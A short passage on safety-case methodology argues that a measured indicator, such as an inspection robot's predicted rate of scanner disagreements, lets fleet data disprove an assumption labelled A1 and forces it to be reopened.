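A measured indicator gives the developer a prediction that fleet data can disprove. The safety case for the inspection robot predicts one scanner disagreement every 1,250 hours. If the fleet records one every 200 hours, the developer has to reopen A1, however high its confidence score was.
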